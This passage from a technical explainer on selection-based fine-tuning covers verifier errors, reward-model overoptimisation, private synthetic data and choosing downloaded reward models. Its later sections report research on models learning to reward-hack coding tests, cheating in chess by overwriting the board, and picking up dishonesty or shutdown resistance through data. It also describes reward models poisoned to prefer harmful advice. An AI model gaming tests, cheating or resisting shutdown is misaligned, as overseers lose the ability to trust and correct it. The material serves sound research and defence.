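| Fine-tuning on the expert's critiques and scores | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

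These methods need much less labelled data, but they still need thousands of expert judgements. The rubric for stories drew on ten critiques at a time, but the whole run used about 3,000 judgements, mostly to choose between rubrics and check whether the stories were still improving. Fine-tuning the judge on too few critiques at first made it agree less with the expert. For Haiku, the rubric did no better than the plain instructions.

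The written critiques mattered more than the scores. A judge trained only to predict the expert's scores became unreliable within 200 steps of each update, as its ratings of the policy's stories rose while the expert's opinion of them fell. Training the judge on critiques alone worked as well as training it on both critiques and scores. If an expert has time to review 3,000 answers, it therefore seems better to ask for a paragraph on each than for a score.

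A human expert would be slower and perhaps less consistent than a Claude model, so the savings may not be exactly the same. The policy also learned by reinforcement learning rather than selection. Before any training, a developer using selection can test a judge by having the expert compare the answers the judge scores highest with random answers to the same prompts. If the expert doesn't prefer the high-scoring answers, fine-tuning on them is unlikely to help. Ye and Benton instead measured the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's, which took about 1,000 samples to estimate precisely. Even a positive correlation did not guarantee improvement, because the judge and the expert agreed less as training changed the answers.

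### When the data has to stay private

Some developers have good examples but can't share them. A hospital, for example, may have thousands of patients' questions with doctors' replies but no permission to upload them to a model provider. *RewardDS* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses selection to build a synthetic training set instead.

The hospital trains two small models on its own computers. One learns to write questions and answers like those in the records. The other is a reward model, which learns to prefer the doctors' replies, or the trained small model's answers, to those of an untrained model. The hospital sends both models to the provider but keeps the records. The provider then takes these steps:

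1. The writing model produces synthetic questions and three answers to each.
2. The reward model scores the answers and picks the best one for each question.
3. The provider fine-tunes its large model on the highest-scoring sixth of the resulting pairs.
4. The writing model compares the best and worst answers to each question and describes what could be better.
5. The large model uses these comments to write new answers, and those that score well enough join the next round of training.

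Both small models could memorise patients' details, so the hospital adds random noise to the gradients during their training. This gives them differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. Adding or removing a record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance. The reward model needs this protection too, because the samples it selects also depend on the private records.

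Wang and colleagues tested the method on public datasets that stood in for private ones, with 0.5-billion-parameter models for the hospital's side and Qwen2.5-7B for the provider's. The medical score measures how much an answer overlaps with the doctor's reply, and the programming score is the share of tasks solved in one attempt:

| Method | Medical questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Large model without fine-tuning | 11.5 | 18.8% |
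| Small model trained on the private data | 15.5 | 28.3% |
| Large model trained on unfiltered synthetic data | 10.9 | 25.5% |
| RewardDS | 17.0 | 32.4% |
| RewardDS without the filtering step | 13.1 | 23.0% |
| RewardDS without the rewriting step | 13.4 | 22.3% |

Training the large model on unfiltered synthetic data made it slightly worse at medical questions, but selecting the data first led to a clear improvement. These results are based on word overlap, a crude measure of medical advice, but RewardDS also did better in a separate comparison by a judging model.

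The method still needs labelled data, because both small models learn from the private replies. A hospital with questions but no replies would need one of the other substitutes. The privacy guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. Wang and colleagues set ε to 8 for each small model, for a total of 16, and the theoretical limit on leakage depends on e¹⁶, which is nearly nine million. They point out that companies such as Apple and Google have used similar settings, and real leakage may be far below the limit. A hospital would still be wise to test whether the small models reproduce patients' details before sending them anywhere.

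## What happens when the reward is wrong, hidden or set by someone else?

Selection keeps the answers with the highest rewards, even when they are not the best answers. A verifier's mistakes end up in the training file, especially on hard prompts, and heavy selection with a reward model can make answers worse. A reward that is hidden or controlled by someone else is less of a problem, because the developer only has to know which answer scored highest and can read the chosen answers before training on them.

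### A verifier that makes mistakes

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and a verifier accepts a share τ of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. Then τp of all samples are right and accepted, while f(1 − p) are wrong and accepted. The share of kept answers that are truly right is

τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model succeeds half the time, 90% of the kept answers are right. If the model's success rate is 10%, only half of the kept answers are right, and if it is 1%, only 8% are.

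Drawing more samples helps only up to a limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that draws n answers and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Its chance of being right is the share of accepted answers that are right, multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. As n grows, the chance of an acceptance approaches 1, but the share stays the same. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found a similar limit in experiments. Choosing answers with a reward model or by majority vote stopped improving results at around 100 samples, although further samples kept producing right answers to problems that earlier ones hadn't solved.

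The table applies the 90%/10% verifier to the earlier worked budget, with 16 answers to each of 1,000 maths problems:

| Problems | Success rate | Accepted answers | Of these, wrong | Kept, at most 4 per problem | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 easy | 90% | 5,248 | 64 | 1,600 | 20 |
| 300 medium | 40% | 2,016 | 288 | 1,181 | 169 |
| 300 hard | 5% | 672 | 456 | 647 | 439 |
| Total | | 7,936 | 808 | 3,428 | 628 |

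The cap gives hard problems more weight, which raises the share of wrong answers from 10% to 18%. Balancing the file across problems, which looked like a promising way to catch up with GRPO, therefore needs a very accurate verifier. This verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, and it would have to accept only about 0.5% for 90% of the kept answers to the hard problems to be right.

An easier fix is to drop any problem on which the verifier accepts fewer than 5 of the 16 answers. This would cut the share of wrong answers to 8% but remove 94% of the hard problems and 13% of the medium ones.

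A training file with many errors can still improve a model, provided that the verifier is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. If a model with a 10% success rate learned to perfectly reproduce a file in which half the answers were wrong, its success rate would rise to 50%.

Selection is more sensitive than reinforcement learning to whether a verifier's errors are rejecting right answers or accepting wrong ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that random errors multiply the learning signal in GRPO-style training by roughly τ − f, where τ is the share of right answers the verifier accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. That difference is 0.3 for both a strict verifier with τ = 35% and f = 5% and a lenient one with τ = 95% and f = 65%. But if a model is right 20% of the time, 64% of the answers the strict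 verifier keeps are right, compared with 27% for the lenient one.

Even GRPO seems to do slightly better when the reward is too strict than when it is too lenient. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with artificial errors in the test results. According to Gupta and Joshi, with τ − f at 0.3, the model scored 16.0% when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6% when most were wrongful acceptances. It scored 20.8% without errors.

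A developer who can adjust a verifier's threshold should therefore set it high and draw extra samples. The exception is a verifier that rejects a particular kind of correct answer, such as one in an unusual format, because training would then make that kind rarer.

### How often real verifiers are wrong

Rule-based checkers for maths mostly err by rejecting right answers. On 500 MATH problems, one such checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the answering model were right 10% of the time, only 22% of the answers this judge accepted would be right.

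Tests for programs often err by accepting wrong answers. In one study in the survey, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. This rate reflects deliberate attempts to fool the tests, so ordinary wrong patches may pass much less often.

Asking several judges to vote can help or hurt. Suppose each judge accepts any right answer 80% of the time. Three in ten wrong answers look convincing, and each judge accepts these 70% of the time and never accepts the rest. One judge then accepts 80% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones. A majority vote of very many judges would accept all the right answers and all the convincing wrong ones, which are 30% of wrong answers. If half the samples are right, voting lowers the share of kept answers that are right from 79% to 77%. Iyengar proves that voting lowers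 this share whenever it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH problems, where a third of wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Reward errors do the most harm when a model can learn to trigger them. In one reinforcement learning experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH problems, compared with 76% when no rewards were reversed. In another, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and the model's true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

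With selection, a trick that fools the judge enters the training file only if the model already uses it. Suppose 1% of samples contain a phrase that always fools an otherwise perfect judge. The phrase then appears in about 2% of kept answers on prompts that the model solves half the time, but in 91% on prompts that it solves once in a thousand attempts. Training on the answers to those harder prompts could teach the model to use the phrase everywhere.

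A verifier's error rate can also change between rounds. In another of the surveyed studies, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A developer should therefore measure the error rates in each round, using answers from the latest model.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Selecting answers with a reward model usually improves them at first and later makes them worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with six billion parameters instead of paying for huge numbers of human judgements. They treated this model's scores as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy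 for each small model's score, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and checked the results with the large model.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The change in true score, R, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method, the reward model and its data. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

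The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

The curve is also flat near its peak. Three quarters of the maximum gain comes within the first quarter of the KL divergence needed to reach the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at 4 nats, or about n = 147, but n = 6 already gives about three quarters of the gain and n = 16 about 90%. So a developer who can't locate the peak loses little by staying well below it.

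Part of the problem is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the answer with the highest score is likely to be one that the reward model overrates. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal spread, half of the winner's apparent advantage would be real. More selection would then improve true quality by less than the scores suggest, but would never reduce it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must have another cause, most likely that the reward model is less accurate on unusual answers. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of the answers in its training data.

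One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 chose "A sponge". Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, which the small reward model scored much higher than the sponge and the large one much lower. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, which the large model scored even higher than the sponge, so the decline is clear only when averaged over many prompts.

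More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. This held for both best-of-n and an estimate of the ideal reinforcement learning policy. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so selection should be light when the reward model was trained on little data.

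DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

### Remedies for over-optimisation

The simplest remedy is to choose n by testing. The developer has experts judge the winners at several values of n on a few dozen prompts, and uses the value with the best results. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best n from answers that have both a reward-model score and a true score. They argue that true quality has at most one peak or trough as n grows. This holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the reward-model score rises. If it changes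 direction more often, there can be more than one peak, so it is worth testing more than two or three values of n.

Another remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks an answer at random with a probability proportional to e^(λr). These are the weights from the earlier estimator of the optimal policy, with λ in place of 1/β. A large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 ignores the scores. A value in between picks overrated answers less often than ordinary best-of-n does, but it also picks the best answer less often. Khalaf and colleagues found that soft selection with a well-chosen λ clearly beat ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reported more modest results with models that control robots. Good settings beat the original policy by 8–9 points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain, and no single setting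 was best for every kind of error.

A developer can also penalise answers that are unusual for the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers. When it predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike anything the reward model has learned to judge, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. They tested this on answers from Llama 3.2 3B to GSM8K and to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

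| Choosing the answer by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline. But on BIG-Bench Hard, ignoring the reward model worked best, so that reward model was unsuitable for the task and should have been replaced first. The penalty also requires access to the reward model's internals, which a service that returns only scores doesn't provide.

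Yu and colleagues designed their method as an alternative to regularised selection, which keeps the distribution of chosen answers close to the base model's. They consider regularised selection too cautious because it penalises all unusual answers equally, including good ones.

Averaging several reward models is an easier remedy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the gap between the result of optimisation and the ideal shrinks like 1/√m when m reward models are averaged. Averaging helps only to the extent that the models' errors differ. If all of them overrate long answers, their average does too. Language models used as judges share many of their errors, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges are equivalent to about two independent votes.

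Over-optimisation also affects models trained on selected samples. In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Kim, Jeong and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt, kept the 10 with the highest rewards and fine-tuned the image generator on them. With poor reward models, the trained generators left out objects or drew the wrong number of them. The researchers then combined two reward models and changed the reward to measure how much better an image fitted its own prompt, such as "two dogs", than similar prompts, such as "three dogs". People judged the resulting generator's images to be the better match for their prompts about twice as often as they judged them the worse match.

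### Is selection safer than reinforcement learning?

One round of selection can change the policy only so much, which might make selection seem safer. Best-of-16 moves the policy at most 1.84 nats from the base model and makes no answer more than 16 times as likely. If one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward and always gets the highest score, best-of-16 returns such an answer 0.16% of the time.

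Repeated rounds remove this protection. If fine-tuning reproduced each selection perfectly, k rounds of best-of-n would equal one round of best-of-n^k, and the exploit would appear in 2.5% of answers after two rounds, 34% after three and 99.9% after four. Real fine-tuning is less exact, so the exploit would probably spread more slowly. The limit also applies only to best-of-n itself, so a model trained for many passes on the selected answers can move further from the base model than best-of-n did. A developer using a commercial service usually can't measure how far.

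Selection isn't clearly better than reinforcement learning either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, so the two methods don't carry the same risk at the same divergence. Compared at the same reward-model score, they gave more similar results, and reinforcement learning had the higher peak true score. The KL penalty, often described as a safeguard, had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early.

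A single round with a modest n is safer mainly because it optimises less. Developers who want more rounds should collect new judgements along the way. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k stages, with a newly trained reward model for each, would raise the final true score by βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across stages. They tested neither assumption. Still, selection should benefit for the same reason, which is that new judgements cover the kinds of answers the current model writes.

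### When only the ranking is visible

Best-of-n needs only a ranking of the answers to each prompt. Rescaling the scores doesn't change which answer is chosen as long as their order stays the same, even if the rescaling differs from prompt to prompt. Gao and colleagues relied on this to recalibrate their reward models after the experiments without changing the best-of-n results.

GRPO depends on the values of the scores as well as their order. Squaring the Copernicus scores turns 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0 into 1.0, 0.56, 0.25 and 0. Best-of-4 still picks the first answer, but the third answer's GRPO weight changes from −0.17 to −0.54, so training pushes it down about three times as hard. Thresholds and soft best-of-n also depend on the values.

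This makes selection useful when an outside company scores the answers and won't explain how. The company could switch from percentages to a private index without disrupting selection. Rounding does matter, though, because if a service gives only whole stars and half the answers get five, the ratings provide no way to choose among those answers.

People can also do the ranking. An editor can pick the best of four drafts, which is enough for selection, and most people find this easier than scoring each draft consistently out of ten.

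Logged feedback, such as customer ratings of past answers, is harder to use because it usually includes only one answer to each question. The developer has to compare ratings across questions, so the kept answers tend to be ones to easy questions or ones rated by generous customers. Comparing each rating with the average for similar questions partly corrects this. The answers may also come from an older model, but FeedME showed that a company can still build a useful product from highly rated samples from mixed sources.

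The same flexibility helps when a provider's graders fit the task poorly. A text-similarity grader may give a high score to an answer that copies the reference but leaves out the word "not". In hosted reinforcement learning, that score directly affects the next update. The service then keeps the checkpoints that the same grader scores highest, which may be the most over-optimised. A developer who selects samples can instead use the grader to narrow 16 answers to three and have a person choose among them.

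### Reading the file before training

A developer can correct the selected answers before any weights change, as Dong and colleagues did when unwanted emoji appeared in their training data. Developers can also log samples in reinforcement learning, but the model has usually learned from them by the time anyone reads them.

Checking a random sample of the file gives a rough error rate. If a reader finds nothing wrong in 300 answers, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But starting with the hard prompts is more efficient. In the worked example, answers to hard prompts make up 19% of the capped file and contain 70% of its errors. Checking those 647 answers by hand would reduce the file's error rate from 18% to about 6%.

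Comparing the kept answers with the rejected ones can reveal what the reward favours. If 20% of kept answers begin with "Certainly" but only 3% of rejected ones do, the developer should find out why before training. Length, formatting and common opening phrases are easy to measure. The comparison can also help the developer learn about a hidden reward, as long as they have stored the rejected answers.

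Reviewers who read the samples can still miss problems. A reviewer without medical training may approve confident but dangerous advice, and even correct answers can pass on traits that no reader would notice in the text.

### What selection cannot repair

If the reward doesn't measure a quality, selection can improve it only by accident. The estimator from Monteiro Paes and colleagues implies that the change in such a quality depends on how it varies with the score in the base model's samples. For best-of-n with scores that follow bell curves, the change in standard deviations is the correlation times the gain in the score. Best-of-16 raises the score by 1.77 standard deviations, so a quality with no correlation to the score doesn't change, and one with a correlation of −0.3 falls by about half a standard deviation. A larger n increases this loss.

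Suppose a client's hidden test checks whether a program gives the right output but not whether anyone can maintain it. The contractor can't tell which programs are readable by analyzing the client's scores. They can add a readability review, but that creates a second reward.

If the criterion changes between rounds, the model may produce few answers that meet the new one. For example, if a client prefers short answers in March and thorough ones in April, the March round will have made thorough answers rare. Meta's practice of reusing the best answers from earlier rounds would make this worse, because those answers were selected under the old criterion. Best-of-n ignores the reward's scale, but that doesn't help here because the ranking has changed.

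The developer can at least detect a change in the client's criterion by resubmitting the same 50 pairs of answers every round and checking whether the preferences stay the same. If many switch, it is best to return to the original model and rescore all the stored samples, including the rejected ones. But if the criterion keeps changing, each round will train the model to meet one that the client no longer uses.

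### Choosing a reward model that someone else trained

Many developers download a reward model instead of training one, and they often choose it from a public ranking. This works fairly well for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with how well each model chose among 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests, and found a correlation of 0.87. The models ranged from poor to excellent, so the correlation may be lower among the top few.

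The ranking predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similar final averages of about 60. Some high-scoring reward models did clearly worse because they started from a different model than the policy or were trained on different kinds of prompts.

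PPO may be more demanding because it moves the policy further from the answers the reward model can score accurately. If so, rejection-sampling fine-tuning should behave like best-of-n in the first round and more like PPO after many rounds. The researchers did not test this prediction, so a reward model from the same family as the policy is the safer choice for a developer planning several rounds.

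A good benchmark score also doesn't prove that a reward model is safe. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, started with the reward model at the top of Malik and colleagues' list. They trained it on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred one gave harmful medical advice, and trained another copy on harmful financial advice. They then tested both on eight subjects, including law, sport and home safety:

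| Training | Prefers harmful advice, all eight subjects | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 83.8 |
| Harmful medical advice | 87.6% | 78.5 |
| Harmful financial advice | 97.6% | 79.0 |

Both altered models still scored higher on RewardBench 2 than an unaltered model from the same developer, which scored 77.9. Someone who picked a reward model by its overall score could therefore choose one that prefers dangerous advice in almost every subject.

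The cause was the harmful content rather than the extra training alone. A copy trained to prefer politer answers among medically sound ones chose harmful advice in only 9.5% of pairs. That training also shrank the average score gap between sound and harmful answers from 37 points to 3. Best-of-n would have been mostly unaffected because the order usually stayed the same, but soft selection with the old λ would have become much more random.

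Puri and Prakash did not use the altered models to train a policy. In a single round, the damage would depend on how often the base model gives harmful advice. If it does so once in 1,000 answers and the reward model always ranks that advice first, 1.6% of the answers kept by best-of-16 would be harmful. Later rounds could raise that share quickly. Before using a downloaded reward model, a developer can test it on a few hundred pairs of sound and harmful answers on several subjects. The unaltered model scored the sound answer higher in all 799 of the researchers' pairs, so even a few failures on similarly clear pairs would be a good reason to choose a different one.

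## What else does a model learn from the selected samples?

A model can learn bad behaviour from a file that contains only good answers. Fine-tuning reinforces the whole answer, including reasoning that the filter didn't check. It can also pass on traits of the model that wrote the answers, even when no reader could find those traits in the text. It can also make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Removing bad samples is worth doing, but the developer also has to test the trained model.

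### Learning to cheat from honest answers

ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on LessWrong, trained GPT-4o-mini on honest solutions to coding problems and got a model that cheated more often. Each problem came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test demanded the answer 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. An honest program fails that test. A program can pass it only by recognising the particular input and returning the wrong answer, and the researchers counted any such program as a hack.

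They built the training file in three steps:

1. They sampled answers from GPT-4o-mini with a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. A language model acting as judge labelled 28% of the answers as hacks.
2. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected ones that weren't hacks, and deleted any hacks that remained. They then read through much of the file and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 answers.
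3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers without the system prompt.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the system prompt in the training file, hacking fell instead.

They also report that training on the honest file produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on a file of only hacks. One reader objected that the file of hacks still included the prompt asking for them, so the model may have learned to hack only when told to. The objection is fair, and the comparison with the original model is better evidence.

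The likely cause is the reasoning before each program. Half of the kept answers mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one answer, the model noticed that the tests seemed to require the first of three numbers instead of the largest, planned to return the first, and then wrote a correct program anyway. Because the filter approved the program, training reinforced the plan too.

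A made-up example shows how this can outweigh the honest endings. Suppose a model normally thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its answers, and 40% of those answers end in a hack, so its hacking rate is 4%. The system prompt raises the share of answers with such thinking to 60%. After the filter removes the hacks, 47% of the remaining answers still contain it. If the trained model reproduces that share, and the honest endings halve the chance that such thinking leads to a hack, from 40% to 20%, the hacking rate is 9%, more than twice what it was.

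The same training would reduce hacking in a model that started with a hacking rate of 30%. This fits what happened when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

The experiment was small, and the researchers confirmed the effect only on these coding problems and a multiple-choice version of them. They think it is almost certainly not why leading models hack rewards today. They haven't tried training on the programs alone, which would show whether the reasoning causes the effect.

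Still, the third step is common because leaving long instructions out of the training file saves money on every later answer. The model then also learns any unwanted effects of the instructions that the filter doesn't check for.

### Traits that no reader can see

The reasoning in those answers was visible, but a model can also learn a trait that isn't visible in its training samples. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. A model called the teacher receives a system prompt saying, for example, that it loves owls, and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes anything that isn't a correctly formatted list. A second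 copy of the same model, the student, trains on 10,000 of these lists without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's. A control student, trained on lists from a teacher with no special prompt, does not.

The effect can be very large, but it is unreliable. When the teacher's prompt favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen2.5-7B student named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. For some animals, however, the Qwen student named the teacher's favourite less often than the control did, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect with any trait.

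Reading the lists carefully would not have helped. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The effect is also not limited to numbers, since *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new kinds of training task it tried.

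### Why a shared base matters

Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A short calculation suggests why. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from. The teacher's weights are θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction in which the trait moved them and ε is a small distance. Training the student on the teacher's answers then moves it, on average, by about

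δ = ηε · FΔ,

where η is the learning rate and F is a matrix that records how much each change in the weights alters the model's answers to the training prompts. This matrix, the Fisher information, has the property that ΔᵀFΔ is never negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) works out the consequence. The squared distance between student and teacher changes by

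‖δ‖² − 2ε · δᵀΔ,

so any small enough step that overlaps with Δ brings the student closer to the teacher, and part of that movement strengthens the trait. If the student has a different base, its weights have no such relation to the teacher's, and the argument fails.

In practice the condition is a matter of degree. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, passed animal preferences between small models that differed in controlled ways. They counted a run as a success if the student named the animal with a higher probability than every control student:

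| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, pre-training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is usually weak, but one run with different starting weights and data order reached 61 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to Qwen students. After training on the teacher's numbers, the students named its favourite animal no more often than the untrained model did.

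Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. In their experiments it appeared only at some sizes of the small matrices that LoRA adds, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from training, but in only 13% when tested without a system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so "artifact" may be too strong. Even if the effect were limited to LoRA, it would still matter to many customers. Microsoft trains with LoRA and doesn't let customers choose the matrix size, and Nief and colleagues note that the original experiments found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

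### When a model trains on its own samples

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning meets the shared-base condition better than almost any other method. In the first round, though, the writer and the student are the same model, so ε is zero and there is no difference to pass on. Without selection, training on a model's own samples has no effect on average at the first step, because

Σ π(y) · ∇ ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0.

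The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total can't change. The model changes only through selection and the random drift that comes from using a limited number of samples.

This protection disappears once the writer differs from the student, and a special system prompt during sampling is enough to make it differ, as in the owl experiments. Later rounds can have the same problem, even when a developer retrains the original model each time, as in STaR and ReST-EM. The previous round's model still writes the new samples, which could pass a trait it picked up to the retrained model. None of these experiments tests that, and a weak trait might well fade. The risk seems greater in pipelines like DeepSeek's and Tencent's, where reinforcement learning has already changed the writer substantially.

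Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Owls* that a teacher can pass on more than tastes this way. They altered a Qwen3.6-27B teacher's internal activity so that it always tried to cheat in a chess environment, for example by overwriting the board, and had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on these tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of control teachers. However, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the samples a developer can upload.

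Samples unrelated to a skill were enough to pass it on. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then fine-tuned the original model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, after removing anything about counting letters or spelling. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 44%, and to 60% when they trained only the attention layers of both models. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 27%. The effect can be useful or harmful, and the developer would not see it in the training data in either case.

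Paraphrasing the samples does not reliably prevent the trait from transferring. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that students often acquired it anyway. Freezing some of the student's layers helped only partly and made the student worse at the intended task. A modified training method worked better, but a developer who can only upload examples has to use whatever method the provider runs.

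### Ordinary data with surprising effects

Subliminal learning needs a teacher that has the trait being passed on. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues show that harmless-looking data can also cause unrelated bad behaviour through its content. In one case they mention, a dataset meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, made it more dishonest.

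The researchers searched for more cases automatically. In one method, a language model writes a dataset from each of a set of short descriptions. The researchers fine-tune a small model on each dataset and measure how often the model then shows a chosen behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. Other language models judge whether the data looks natural and whether its effect is easy to guess. A model then edits the best descriptions to produce the next generation. Using this and other methods, the researchers collected 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, most of them built from only about 150 prompts and answers. Many also affected larger models and models from other families.

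Machine-learning researchers who read 64 of the datasets predicted the side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. A developer who reads a training file before using it can catch emoji and wrong answers, but can't count on noticing this kind of side effect.

The collection doesn't show how often normal files have such effects, because Ye and colleagues searched for data that did. Some of the effects are also small, since a dataset could qualify if as few as three test responses showed the behaviour. But selecting samples is also a search over data, so a developer who tries many filters and keeps the one with the best score could find a harmful combination by accident, though this is much less likely than when researchers search for one on purpose.

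### Does avoiding reinforcement learning avoid reward hacking?

Selecting samples by reward can lead to reward hacking, though some developers may choose it because they associate the problem with reinforcement learning. Expert iteration also optimises for reward, so a trick that earns the highest score can spread from round to round. The reward and the amount of optimisation may therefore matter more than the algorithm. A reward for results, such as passing tests or closing a sale, favours any trick that gets the result. With either method, having a reviewer judge the proposed action before anyone carries it out leaves less room for tricks.

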